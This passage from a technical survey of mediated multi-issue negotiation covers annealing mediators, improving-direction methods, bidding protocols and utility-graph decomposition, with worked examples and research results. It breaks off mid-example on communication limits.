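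Each party does better by hill-climbing, whatever the other does. Against a hill-climber it gets 73% instead of 51%, and against an annealer 99% instead of 84%. But if both hill-climb, they get 73% and 74%, when each could have had 84% if both had annealed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. The negotiator's dilemma that Lax and Sebenius described has the same structure, except that the risk there comes from revealing what one wants rather than from accepting a temporary loss that the other side may never match.

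Annealing raises the combined total, but the size of the gain is less certain. In a 2001 working paper on the same simulation, Klein and colleagues put the total for two annealers roughly 40% above that for two hill-climbers, whereas the later figures of 98% and 86% imply a gain of 14%. They also found that about 60% of the negotiations between a hill-climber and an annealer ended in an efficient package, but most of those deals strongly favored the hill-climber.

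The researchers tried several ways out of the dilemma before they changed the mediator. Asking each party to announce how it will vote does not help, because a hill-climber gains by claiming to be an annealer. A party could watch how often the other accepts, since annealers accept more, but the difference became clear only after several hundred proposals. By the hundredth, the draft had already reached 40–60% of the final total score.

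In their tests of this idea, Klein and colleagues had one party begin as an annealer and switch to hill-climbing once it recognised that it was facing a hill-climber. It scored 340 points, compared with 180 for a party that kept annealing. A party that hill-climbed from the start scored 400, so there was still an incentive not to anneal at all. Annealers that started at a low temperature were safe from exploitation, but two such annealers did only slightly better than two hill-climbers. Parties that expect to meet many times have a reason to cooperate, as Raiffa also pointed out, but Klein and colleagues wanted a method that would work for a single deal.

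Andreas Fink proposed another remedy in 2006. Each party has to accept a set number of proposals, such as 100 out of 1,000, but can choose which ones, so no party can refuse everything. Lang and Fink think quotas can probably overcome the dilemma, but they point out that it is then hard for a party to decide whether to use an acceptance on the current draft or save it for a later one that might hurt it less.

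### A mediator that overrules some votes

Klein and colleagues solved the dilemma by having the mediator do the annealing. The parties vote as hill-climbers, each rejecting any draft that lowers its own score. The mediator sometimes continues from a rejected draft, but does so less often as its temperature falls. Because the mediator applies one rule to both parties, neither has to accept a loss voluntarily and hope the other will do the same.

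This did not work well as long as the parties could only accept or reject. The total score was significantly lower than two annealers had achieved. A plain rejection does not tell the mediator whether the party would lose a little or a lot, so the researchers had each party mark its votes as strong or weak. They set the threshold so that about half of the acceptances and half of the rejections were strong. The mediator converts the votes into numbers and adds them up:

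| Vote | Value |
|---|---|
| strong accept | +1 |
| weak accept | 0 |
| weak reject | −1 |
| strong reject | −2 |

The mediator adopts the draft if the sum is zero or more, which happens when both parties accept or when one strongly accepts and the other weakly rejects. The second case is an *override*, in which the draft changes although one party voted against the change. A strong reject always makes the sum negative, even if the other party strongly accepts. The mediator can still adopt a draft with a negative sum, with a probability given by the annealing formula, using the size of the negative sum as the loss. At a temperature of 1, for example, it would adopt a draft with a sum of −1 about 37% of the time, and one that both parties strongly rejected about 2% of the time.

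Overrides can produce trades that two hill-climbers would veto. Suppose the mediator in the buyer's order starts from a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty, worth 20 points to the buyer and 40 to the supplier. It proposes fast delivery. The buyer would gain 50 points and votes strong accept, while the supplier would lose 15 and votes weak reject. The votes add up to zero, so the draft changes and is now worth 70 points to the buyer and 25 to the supplier. The mediator then proposes a high price. The supplier would gain 60 points and votes strong accept, while the buyer would lose 20 and votes weak reject. The draft changes again and is now worth 50 points to the buyer and 85 to the supplier. Both parties are better off than at the start, although each voted against one of the two steps.

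Between the two steps, the draft was worth 25 points to the supplier, whose reservation value is 40. If the proposals had run out then, the supplier would have been left with a deal it should refuse. Real parties would want the right to reject the final text, which Fisher and Ury's version of the procedure gives them.

Hill-climbers can get stuck for two reasons. In the buyer's order, every change hurts one party, even when the other would gain much more. Vote strengths let the mediator recognise and adopt changes where the gain is much larger than the loss. In the contract with two linked clauses, the first step hurts both parties, and they can get past it only if the mediator is willing to adopt drafts they have rejected.

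A further test by Klein and colleagues suggests that one-sided vetoes caused much of the problem. When two hill-climbers voted according to their total score instead of their own, each got a higher score for itself. But this would not help the two firms with their linked clauses, because either clause alone lowers their total from 20 to 15 or less.

With vote strengths, the annealing mediator reached about 99% of the best total score, and each party got 84% of its own best score. Adding more grades of vote did not raise the total. The result assumes honest voting, although a party could gain by marking all of its votes strong. The scheme also lets one party's strong accept outweigh the other's weak reject, so it compares points across the parties, as any total score does.

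Each negotiation ran for 2,500 proposals, partly because most random changes to a fairly good draft make it worse for someone. Klein and colleagues found that hill-climbers usually settled after about 100 proposals and annealers after about 800. Programs can vote thousands of times in moments, but two people voting once a minute would need almost 42 hours to get through 2,500 drafts. The Americans at Camp David needed only about twenty because they chose their changes with some knowledge of what each side wanted. Klein and colleagues suggest that the parties could speed up the search by telling the mediator which issues are closely linked, so that it could settle those together.

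Every vote also reveals something about a party's preferences, and a strong or weak vote reveals more than a plain one, which Lang and Fink count against the method. But the total is small compared with a full score sheet. Each vote has four possible values, or two bits of information, so a party reveals at most 5,000 bits in 2,500 votes. Its scores depend on 5,050 numbers, one for each clause and one for each pair of clauses, so the mediator finds a nearly optimal contract after receiving less than one bit per number.

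The mediator's work requires no judgement. It changes clauses at random, adds up votes and draws random numbers, so a program that both sides trusted could do all of it. The same researchers also designed a version without a mediator, and it did just as well. Their results therefore support a particular way of searching, which they sum up as "conceding early and often", more than the use of an independent third party.

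### From random numbers to real deals

The simulation uses random numbers for preferences. Real preferences aren't random, and the difference could affect the results in either direction. The simulation also links every clause to every other. Robu and Klein, writing more than twenty years later, consider it highly unlikely that real preferences contain so many links. With fewer links, parties would have less trouble finding concessions that hurt them little, so direct bargaining might do better than it did in these tests.

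The simulation, however, links issues only in pairs. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the preferences fairly easy to search, and that links among three or more issues are common in real contracts. Their mediator might fall well short of 99% on such contracts, and they suggest it might need a different search method.

Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization*, tried the single-text method on preferences that come from a physical problem. Two internet providers operate Wi-Fi access points in the same area and must choose one of 11 radio channels for each. Nearby access points interfere if their channels are too similar, so the layout of the network determines which issues are linked. A provider's score is the total connection quality of its devices. The mediator changes one access point's channel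 at a time, and the providers vote as hill-climbers or as annealers.

Across 600 simulated networks, the advantage of annealing over hill-climbing grew with network size. With about 15 access points and 15 other devices, the two methods were practically tied. With about 100 access points and 500 other devices, annealers reached a total of 208 against 188 for hill-climbers when the access points were scattered at random, and 222 against 206 when they were in a grid. The annealers also beat a standard optimisation program that had complete information about both providers, and ran roughly eight to ten times faster on the largest networks.

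This is good evidence that the benefit of accepting temporary losses does not depend on random matrices, but not that selfish providers would accept them, because Marsa-Maestre and colleagues compared the two methods without having a hill-climber negotiate with an annealer. They also did not test a mediator that anneals on the parties' behalf.

Whether an improvement from 94% to 99% would matter in practice depends on what the parties could get without a deal. Suppose the best possible total is 100 points, and the two sides' reservation values add up to 80. A deal worth 94 gives them 14 points more than no deal would, and one worth 99 gives them 19 more, which is over a third larger. If their reservation values add up to only 20, the gain rises from 74 to 79, or about 7%. The random matrices don't show which case is more typical, because the researchers did not model what the parties would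 do if the talks failed.

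## Mediators that ask for directions of improvement or for bids

From a plain vote, a mediator learns whether a party likes a draft, but not what would improve it. The mediator in Klein and colleagues' simulation therefore worked through 2,500 random changes. Other researchers have designed mediators that ask for more information. Some ask each party which direction to move the draft in, and others ask each party to identify groups of packages it likes and state what they are worth.

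### Moving the draft in a direction both sides like

Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999), in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, deal with continuous issues, such as price or date, which can take any value on a scale. Their mediator starts from a draft and finds the direction in which each party would most like to move it. It then picks a compromise direction, asks the parties how far to go, and repeats this from the new draft. Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen (2004), in *An E-learning Module on Negotiation Analysis*, describe the method as a mathematical version of Raiffa's single negotiating text.

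Suppose two parties must set the summer and winter water levels of a lake, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Party A wants both levels at 0 and gives winter four times the weight of summer. Party B wants both at 10 and gives summer four times the weight of winter. If *x* is the summer level and *y* the winter level, their losses (the lower the better) are

A's loss = *x*² + 4*y*²

B's loss = 4(*x* − 10)² + (*y* − 10)².

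The mediator's first draft splits both issues down the middle, at (5, 5), which costs each party 125 points. From there, A's loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, −4), which lowers the winter level by four units for every unit off the summer level. B's falls fastest in the direction (4, 1). The mediator draws the two directions as arrows of equal length, so that neither party gains influence by having stronger feelings, and takes the direction halfway between them. If *g*ᴬ and *g*ᴮ are the parties' own arrows and |*g*| is an arrow's length, the compromise is

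direction = ½(*g*ᴬ/|*g*ᴬ| + *g*ᴮ/|*g*ᴮ|).

Here it points along (1, −1), so the summer level rises by one unit for every unit the winter level falls. After a step of size *t*, each party's loss is 125 − 30*t* + 5*t*², which is lowest at *t* = 3. Both parties therefore choose a step of 3, and the draft moves to (8, 2), where each loses 80 points. If they had chosen different steps, the mediator would have taken the shorter one. At (8, 2), A would like to lower both levels equally and B would like to raise both equally. These directions are exactly opposed, so any small change that helps one party hurts the other, and the mediator stops.

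Changing either level alone would have helped one party and hurt the other, but the compromise direction is a trade that changes both together. Each new draft is better for both parties than the last, so the mediator never needs an override. If the talks end early, the parties keep what they have gained so far.

Few people could state their preferred direction as a pair of numbers. Joint Gains, a web program that acts as the mediator in this method, asks only which of two packages a party prefers. At (5, 5) it might ask A to choose between (4, 5) and (5, 4). A would lose 116 points at the first and 89 at the second, so it would choose the second, which shows that winter matters more to it. Further comparisons narrow down the direction, and another series finds the best step. Ehtamo and colleagues report that the program has been used successfully on a real problem of lake and river regulation.

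#### Where the draft starts, and how many parties there are

The compromise direction treats the parties equally at each step, but the first draft can still favour one of them. If the mediator starts at (4, 4), closer to A's ideal, the process ends near (6.7, 1.1). A's loss falls from 80 to about 51 and B's from 180 to about 121. That deal is as efficient as (8, 2), but much better for A. Ehtamo and colleagues suggest running the method from several starting points to map the efficient frontier. The parties are then left to choose among the deals it finds.

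With two parties, moving halfway between their preferred directions always helps both, unless those directions are exactly opposite. With three, moving in the average direction can hurt someone. Suppose three parties want to move the draft at compass bearings of 90°, 80° and 300°. The average direction is about 59°, which is 119° from the third party's preferred bearing, so moving that way makes the draft worse for that party. A bearing of 15° is within 90° of all three, so a short enough step that way would help everyone. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extended the method to find such directions for any number of parties.

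*Generating Pareto Solutions in Two-Party Negotiations by Adjusting Artificial Constraints* (Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 1999) describes a related method that uses a line instead of arrows. The parties consider only packages that meet an artificial restriction, which the mediator adjusts. For the lake, the mediator might draw a line through (5, 5) and ask each party for its favourite point on it. On the line *x* + 2*y* = 15, A would choose (7.5, 3.75) and B would choose about (9.1, 2.9). The mediator then tilts the line to *x* + *y* = 10, where both choose (8, 2). Everything A likes better than that point lies on one side of the line and everything B likes better lies on the other, so no package is better for both.

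#### Smooth preferences, and what the compromise gives away

Ehtamo and colleagues state that improving directions lead to an efficient deal "under fairly general assumptions". These assumptions matter most when issues are linked. When the parties' improving directions are opposed, no small change benefits both, but a larger change might. In the lake example, no larger change does, because each party's loss rises steadily with distance from a single ideal point. But a manufacturer whose parts must all run on the same voltage has separate peaks in value with poor packages between them, so the method could stop at the wrong peak. If the only choices are 12 and 24 volts, there is also no small step to take.

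The method reveals little to the mediator, but it may reveal a good deal to the other party. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2012), in *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior*, point out that either party can work out the other's direction from the announced one. The announced compromise lies halfway between the two arrows, so B's arrow is the mirror image of A's around it. In the lake example, A can work out after one announcement that B cares four times as much about summer, and could then misreport its own direction to its advantage. With three parties, A would learn only the combined effect of the other two arrows.

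Barzanti and Mastroleo's remedy is for each party to report a random direction that matches its true one only on average. Some of the resulting compromises will hurt a party, which then chooses a step of zero and leaves the draft unchanged. The mediator stops after *M* failed attempts in a row. If each attempt has a probability *ε* of helping both sides, the probability that all *M* fail even though a joint gain exists is (1 − *ε*)^*M*, or about 3% when *ε* is one half and *M* is 5. In their simulations of a fishing-rights negotiation, when the mediator stopped after five failures, the draft's final distance from the efficient frontier averaged 1.6% of its starting distance.

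The noise may protect the parties less than it seems to. Barzanti and Mastroleo note that under the original method a party can ask for tiny steps and collect many announcements from almost the same draft. A party could do the same under the random version and average out much of the noise.

In the original two-party method, the mediator keeps little information from the parties. They could write down their preferred directions, exchange them simultaneously and work out the halfway direction themselves. They would need a third party only to ensure that neither saw the other's direction before committing to its own.

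### Bidding on regions of the deal

*Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) presents a different protocol for linked issues. In its model, a party's preferences consist of regions, each worth a number of points. A region covers a range of settlements on one or more issues, and a package's score is the total points of the regions that contain it. The score jumps only at the edges of regions, so a party often has no preferred direction to report.

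Suppose a buyer and a supplier must choose a delivery week from 1 to 10 and an order of 1,000 to 10,000 units, in whole thousands. The buyer gets 40 points if delivery falls in weeks 3–7 and the order is 2,000–6,000 units, and 45 points if delivery falls in weeks 5–9 and the order is 4,000–8,000 units. A deal that meets both conditions gives it 85 points. The supplier gets 50 points for weeks 6–10 and 5,000–9,000 units. It gets 80 points for weeks 1–4 and 1,000–3,000 units, perhaps because it has finished stock to clear.

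With 100 packages, both parties could list them all. In a larger deal, each party's program picks packages at random and improves each one by annealing. Klein and colleagues' mediator used this technique on the shared draft, but here each program applies it privately to its own party's score. For every package that ends up above a set threshold, the program finds the regions that contain it and submits their overlap as a *bid*, along with its worth to that party. The mediator tries every combination of one bid from each party, keeps those whose bids share at least one package, and chooses the one with the highest total worth.

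| Buyer's bid | With the supplier's 50-point bid | With the supplier's 80-point bid |
|---|---|---|
| weeks 5–7, 4,000–6,000 units (85 points) | total 135 | no overlap |
| weeks 5–9, 4,000–8,000 units (45 points) | total 95 | no overlap |
| weeks 3–7, 2,000–6,000 units (40 points) | total 90 | total 120 |

The best combination is worth 135 points and leaves the parties with delivery in week 6 or 7 and an order of 5,000 or 6,000 units. Finding it did not require a series of small concessions. But if both sides use a threshold of 60 points and bid on nothing worth less, the buyer submits only its 85-point bid and the supplier only its 80-point bid. These bids do not overlap, so the negotiation fails even though several deals would have given both sides points.

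The mediator finds the highest total among the bids it receives, which may not be the highest possible. A party's random samples may miss a narrow region. For example, a region that covers half the settlements on each of ten issues contains fewer than one package in a thousand. In Ito and colleagues' simulations, the protocol still did substantially better than existing methods when there were many packages and the issues were linked.

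#### Why more parties mean more failures

The number of possible combinations of bids multiplies with each party that joins. Ito and colleagues found it practical for the mediator to check about 6.4 million combinations, so with *N* parties each may submit only about 6,400,000^(1/*N*) bids. That limit is about 2,530 bids each for two parties and fewer than five each for ten.

This limit can be severe. Suppose a deal has six issues with ten possible settlements each, and every bid covers three neighbouring settlements on each issue. If bids are scattered at random, the probability that *N* bids, one from each party, share a settlement on a given issue is (6 × 3^*N* − 5 × 2^*N*)/8^*N*. A deal exists only if the bids share a settlement on all six issues.

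| Parties | Bids allowed per party | Expected number of combinations that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,530 | 144,000 |
| 3 | 186 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 50 | 6 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.02 |

Real parties' bids are not random, and wider bids would overlap more often, but the calculation fits what happened in practice. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008) report in *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* that the earlier protocols often failed to produce an agreement among five or more parties. They reduced the failures by having a few representatives, the parties that had revealed most about their preferences, look for a deal first and then put it to the others. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) instead had the parties and the mediator narrow the set of possible deals in several phases, which was practical for up to ten parties.

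#### Narrow peaks

Failures also become common when each party's best packages lie on narrow peaks. A program that bids only on its highest scores will then submit many tiny regions, which are unlikely to overlap with anyone else's. Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues addressed this in *Effective Bidding and Deal Identification for Negotiations in Highly Nonlinear Scenarios* (2009). They had each party rank its possible bids by a quality factor,

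*Q* = *u*^*α* × *v*^*β*,

where *u* is what the bid is worth to the party, *v* is the number of packages it covers, and *α* and *β* set the importance of each. Take one bid worth 90 points that covers 10 packages, and another worth 60 that covers 1,000. A party that ignores size (*α* = 1, *β* = 0) prefers the first. With *α* and *β* both at one half, the first has a quality of 30 and the second about 245, so the party submits the second. The mediator also stops checking every combination and instead tries bids at random, favouring those with a high *Q*.

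Bidding broadly makes agreement more likely, but it requires each party to offer packages it likes less. A party that bids narrowly against one that bids broadly can get a deal close to the one it likes best, while two narrow bidders may get no deal. The annealers in Klein and colleagues' simulation ran a risk similar to the broad bidder's when they accepted losses that a hill-climber did not match.

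### Learning from "better" and "worse"

A mediator can also keep the single text but ask the parties for a little more than acceptance or rejection. In *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback* (2014), by Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker, the mediator begins with a random package and then changes one issue at a time. After each change, every party says whether the new package is better than the last one, worse or the same. The mediator uses the replies to work out which settlements each party prefers on each issue, so its later proposals are less random. In the paper's simulations, this led fairly quickly to reasonably good outcomes for all the parties.

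Like plain votes, these replies do not show how strongly a party feels. In the three-issue order, the mediator would learn that the buyer wants fast delivery and the supplier slow delivery, but not which of them has more points at stake. The mediator would learn some of this from strong and weak votes, or from asking about a package in which two issues change at once.

Links between issues can also mislead the mediator. The manufacturer that needs matching parts will say that switching to a 24-volt battery makes the draft worse if the motor and charger are 12-volt, and better if they are both 24-volt. A mediator that took the first reply as a general preference for 12-volt batteries would avoid drafts in which all three parts are 24-volt.

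*Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) uses a mediator that asks for amounts instead. This mediator works within one side of the negotiation, such as a group of friends buying a trip from a travel agency. The agency does not know that it is dealing with a group. Before each offer, the mediator takes the issues one at a time and privately asks each friend what settlement they need on that issue to reach their current target score. It adopts the most demanding answer and stops asking friends who have reached their target.

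Suppose two friends each have a target of 0.6. One gives price a weight of 70% and the hotel 30%, and the other gives price 20% and the hotel 80%. Both issues are scored from 0, the worst for the friends, to 1, the best. If the mediator asks both about price, the second friend will demand a score of 1, because even the lowest price contributes only 0.2 of the 0.6 that friend needs. The offer to the agency then has a price score of 1 and a hotel score of 0.5.

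The protocol therefore lets members give up their say on issues that matter little to them. If the second friend leaves the price to the first, the first needs only 0.86 on price, and the second needs about 0.54 on the hotel. Both still reach 0.6, and the agency gets a noticeably better price in return for a slightly better hotel.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues prove that every member will support the resulting offer, assuming that the issues are independent and that all members want each one to move the same way, as buyers all want a lower price. A buyer and a supplier want opposite things, so the same mediator could not work between them.

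### Matching the questions to the deal

| Protocol | What each party reveals | Issues it suits | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving directions | preferred direction and step size from each draft, through comparisons | continuous issues with smooth scores | each draft is at least as good for everyone as the last; the final one is efficient if scores have a single peak |
| Bidding | its better regions and their worth | linked issues, including those with jagged scores | the highest total among the submitted bids, if any overlap |
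| Better, worse or the same | how each package compares with the last | separate choices, preferably independent | no guarantee of efficiency |
| Mediation within a team | the settlement it needs on each issue | independent issues on which members want the same things | every member supports the offer |

Buyers and suppliers often negotiate over a mixture of issues. A contract may include a price on a continuous scale, a choice between two technical standards, and a delivery schedule that works with only one of them. A mediator could first use bids to find a promising combination of standard and schedule, then ask for directions of improvement to adjust the price and quantities. The second stage could not correct a bad choice in the first, because it would only improve the deal within the combination already chosen.

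Bidding also gives the mediator the most valuable information, since a party's bids show which packages it likes best and how many points each is worth to it. A program can find where the bids overlap, but whoever runs it must not reveal anything except the final deal.

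## Mediators that split a large deal into smaller parts

Few large contracts link every issue to every other. In a contract to run a town's buses, for example, the layout of the depot may have nothing to do with the timetable. A mediator can use this to avoid searching the whole deal at once. Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005), in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, represent a party's preferences as a *utility graph*, in which each issue is a point and a line joins any two linked issues. If removing a few points would split the graph into separate groups, the mediator can deal with those issues first and then settle each group separately.

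### Connecting issues

Suppose the town and a bus company have eight yes-or-no issues to settle. One is whether the buses will be electric. Four concern the depot, such as whether to install chargers, and three concern the timetable, such as whether to run a night service. Electric buses need chargers and are quiet enough to run at night, so the choice of bus affects both the depot and the timetable. The depot and timetable issues don't directly affect each other.

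There are 2^8 = 256 packages, but the mediator can find the best one without checking them all. Once it fixes the type of bus, the best depot arrangement is the same whatever the timetable. The mediator first assumes diesel buses, and looks for the best of the 16 depot arrangements and the best of the 8 timetables. It then does the same for electric buses. In this example, the two parties' scores add up as follows:

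| Buses | Points for the buses themselves | Best depot arrangement | Best timetable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diesel | 0 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| electric | −10 | 60 | 30 | 80 |

The best package includes electric buses and scores 80 in total. Two separate committees could not have found it, because the depot committee would have asked for electric buses and the timetable committee for diesel.

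The mediator evaluated 16 + 8 = 24 partial packages for each type of bus, or 48 in all, instead of 256. In general, if *c* connecting issues separate a group of *p* issues from a group of *q* issues, the number of evaluations is

2^*c* × (2^*p* + 2^*q*),

compared with 2^(*c* + *p* + *q*) for checking every package. The saving grows quickly with the size of the groups. With one connecting issue and two groups of ten, the mediator needs 4,096 evaluations instead of about 2.1 million.

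Robu and Klein extend the formula to any number of groups. They calculate that 100 issues in five groups of 20, with six connecting issues, would take about 335 million evaluations, compared with about 10^30 for checking every package. To find the groups, they use hMETIS, a free program that engineers use to divide electronic circuits.

The mediator also has to decide how many groups to make. Fewer, larger groups have fewer issues connecting them, and each connecting issue doubles the work. But each extra issue in the largest group nearly doubles it too. For graphs of 1,000 issues, Robu and Klein calculate that the work is lowest with around 40 groups of about 25 issues each.

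### Leaving some links out

*An Approach to Scalable Multi‐Issue Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2012) uses a rougher method. The mediator also divides the issues into groups, but uses the parties' votes to find a contract for each group and then simply joins the contracts.

In *The Effect of Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2011), each party's program removes a few of the links that bridge different parts of its own graph of issues, until the issues fall into clusters. It sends the clusters to the mediator, which merges any that overlap. For example, if one party puts delivery with packaging and the other puts packaging with storage, the mediator puts all three in one group.

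The mediator then ignores any links that remain between groups. In the bus contract, it might group the choice of bus with the depot and settle on electric buses. The parties might then vote on the timetable group without considering the buses, and choose a long express route that an electric bus cannot finish on one charge.

Even so, grouping helped in their simulations. With 500 voting rounds in total, the mediator came closer to the best total score by using 50 on each of ten groups than by using all 500 on the whole contract. Grouping helped more when there were few links between the groups, because the mediator ignored those links.

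Grouping issues also helps when parties submit bids on regions of the deal, since bids on a few issues overlap more often than bids on all of them. In *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation* (2010), by Fujita, Ito and Klein, the bidding protocol without groups reached the highest total scores in small negotiations but failed every time in a larger one. With groups, it seldom failed. Using more groups made failures rarer still but lowered the deals' total scores.

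### Asking for values or for comparisons

Robu and Klein's mediator keeps all the links, so it can guarantee an efficient package if the parties answer truthfully. How it finds that package depends on the type of query.

With value queries, the mediator adds the town's and the bus company's answers for each package. It can isolate the effect of the depot by keeping the timetable the same in every question and changing only the depot.

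In Robu and Klein's model, a deal consists of a package and a payment between the parties. Suppose the town and the company are considering the diesel package, which gives the town 35 points and the company 30. The electric package is worth 15 points more in total, so with the right payment it could give them 42.5 and 37.5, and both would prefer it. They could improve on any package with less than the highest total in the same way, so the efficient frontier consists of the package with the highest total combined with every possible payment. The mediator only has to find that package, and the parties can then bargain over the payment.

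With comparison queries, the mediator learns only each party's ranking. Suppose that if the buses are electric, the town ranks four timetables A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the company ranks them C, A, D, B. The mediator works down the town's list, starting by keeping A, the town's favourite. It drops B because both parties prefer A, keeps C because the company prefers it to A, and drops D because both parties prefer C.

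The mediator does the same for the depot and then combines the surviving timetables and depot arrangements into whole packages. It has to compare the packages too, because a package can be inefficient even if each part is efficient. For example, the town's favourite depot with the company's favourite timetable may be worse for both than the company's favourite depot with the town's favourite timetable. This is the same kind of trade as a high price for fast delivery, but between groups of issues.

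A mediator that asks parties only to compare packages needs more questions than one that asks for values. To rank 16 depot arrangements, each party must make about 45 comparisons, but could give the same ranking by answering 16 value queries. In Robu and Klein's tests on graphs of up to 100 issues, the mediator needed between 4 and 5.5 times as many comparison queries as value queries. Comparisons also don't show which package has the highest total value, so the mediator finishes with a set of efficient packages, and someone still has to choose one.

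### How the pattern of links affects the cost

Robu and Klein tested the method on 50 yes-or-no issues with 50 links between pairs of them. They arranged the links into three kinds of graph. In a *random* graph, every pair of issues is equally likely to be linked. In a *small-world* graph, most links join neighbouring issues and a few join distant ones. In a *scale-free* graph, a few issues have many links, as the choice of bus does, and most have only one or two.

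| Pattern of links | Connecting issues | Average number of value queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

Checking every package would take about 10^15 queries, and even on random graphs the mediator needed less than a billionth of that number. Scale-free graphs are the easiest because they split into separate parts once the mediator has fixed the few issues with many links.

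Robu and Klein expect scale-free patterns to be common in practice, since researchers have found them in online commerce and transport networks. But those studies measured connections between things like websites, which may not resemble the links in a person's preferences over a contract. Robu and Klein also think the number of links probably matters more than the number of issues. The 100-clause contract that Klein and colleagues gave their annealing mediator had a link between every pair of clauses, so no choice of connecting issues would split it.

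The number of links can also rise when the mediator combines the two parties' preferences, because it must search for groups in a merged graph containing every link that matters to either party. If the town and the company each have 50 links and none coincide, the merged graph has 100. The deal may therefore be hard to split even if each party's own graph would split easily.

#### Thousands of issues

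Robu and Klein ran complete negotiations on scale-free graphs of up to 200 issues. For 500, 1,000 and 2,000 issues, they instead calculated how many queries the mediator would need. For 10,000 issues, they only counted the connecting issues, which made up about 2.5% of the total.

They take that low percentage as a sign that such negotiations may be manageable. But 2.5% of 10,000 is 250 connecting issues, and by their formula the mediator would have to try 2^250 ways of settling them, or about 10^75. No computer could do that, even though the method is vastly faster than checking every package.

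A better procedure could avoid much of this work, because each group depends only on the connecting issues it is linked to. Suppose 50 issues form a chain, each linked only to the next. The mediator can find the best setting of the last issue for each setting of the one before it, then move back one issue and repeat. Each of the 49 links has four combinations to check, so the chain takes about 200 evaluations. Robu and Klein mention that a recursive procedure of this kind could greatly reduce the computation, but their formula does not include it.

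### What the mediator has to know

At ten seconds per question, a person would need about 170 hours to answer 60,669 questions, and more than 2,200 hours to answer those for a random graph. The method therefore suits software agents that already hold their owners' preferences and can answer instantly.

Many of these questions are unnecessary, however. In the 50-issue tests, a party's preferences consist of at most 100 numbers, one for each issue and one for each link. A mediator that knows which issues are linked could ask for the value of each issue alone and of each linked pair together. Subtracting the two separate values from the value of the pair gives the value of the link. After 100 such questions, the mediator could calculate the score of any package. A person might answer 100 questions in an afternoon. Many people would struggle to put numbers on their preferences, though, and designers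 of programs for people have looked for easier ways to ask.

The shorter list would give the mediator a party's complete score sheet, which many parties would want to keep private. The longer procedure also reveals the complete score sheet if it uses value queries, because it covers every combination of issues within every group. The contrast that Robu and Klein draw with auctions then mostly disappears, because the mediator collects the same information, only more slowly. Comparison queries protect a party's privacy better.

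Both kinds of query depend on a correct list of links. A party may not know all of its own links, and may not want to reveal the ones it knows. If the bus company admits that its choice of bus depends on the depot, the town learns where it has leverage. If the mediator misses a link between two groups, it will treat them as separate and may recommend an inefficient package with no sign that anything is wrong.

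Robu and La Poutré (2009) offer a partial answer in *Learning the structure of utility graphs used in multi-issue negotiation* by building buyers' utility graphs automatically from data on earlier negotiations. An online shop with thousands of similar sales could do this, but a town that signs a bus contract once every ten years would have too little data.

The answers also have to be true. Suppose the bus company overstates the cost of electric buses by 20 points, hoping for a larger payment. The electric package then appears to be worth 60 in total, so the mediator recommends diesel, at 65, and the parties together lose 15 points.

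### Is a mediator "almost always needed"?

Robu and Klein introduce their account of mediated protocols by stating that complex deals almost always need a mediator, but they do not test this claim. Their experiments compare the number of queries with the number needed to check every package. None of the experiments has two parties try to reach a deal by exchanging offers. The results show that splitting a deal greatly reduces the amount of searching, but not that an independent third party has to do the splitting.

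Robu had already helped to design a version without a mediator. In the 2005 paper with Somefun and La Poutré, a seller and a buyer exchange offers over a bundle of 50 items and its price, and the seller does the searching. The seller starts with a graph of all the links that buyers in its market might have. After each counteroffer, it raises its estimate of what the buyer would pay for the combinations in that offer by 10% to 40%, and lowers its estimates for the alternatives by the same percentage. It then splits the graph into groups, finds the bundle with the largest estimated joint gains, and offers it at a slightly lower price than before.

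Even when the buyer's preferences were strongly linked and very different from the seller's first guess, the final bundles captured about 97% of the possible joint gains. The two sides agreed on a bundle in fewer than 20 rounds on average. Robu and colleagues compare this with about 2,000 rounds for annealing on 50 issues, and point out that their approach needs no trusted mediator.

These tests were easier than many real negotiations. Only the buyer had linked preferences, while the seller's costs just added up. The seller also knew in advance every link the buyer might have, and its first estimates were right on average. The buyer conceded steadily and never tried to mislead the seller about what it wanted. Two parties with complicated preferences, each trying to hide them, might do much worse.

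Raiffa's worry about openness also applies to this arrangement. By the end, the seller knows fairly well what the buyer would pay for each combination. In the model, the seller lowers its price on a fixed schedule and does not use this knowledge to charge more. A real seller would have a strong incentive to use it, and a buyer who expected this would disguise its preferences. So even if the seller can do the mediator's search, the buyer may still want a neutral party to hold the information.

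### A limit on every protocol

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that some negotiations are too large for any protocol to handle. In the setting it studies, parties divide a set of items, and each party can place any value on a bundle as long as adding an item never lowers that value. This is a special case of bargaining over yes-or-no issues, with one issue per item, so the limit applies to such bargaining too.

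A case with two items, A and B, shows why the problem is hard. The first party values A at 3, B at 4 and both together at 10. The second values A at 6, B at 7 and both at 10. Every way of dividing the items then gives a total of 10:

| First party gets | Second party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A and B | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| A | B | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| B | A | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| A and B | nothing | 10 + 0 = 10 |

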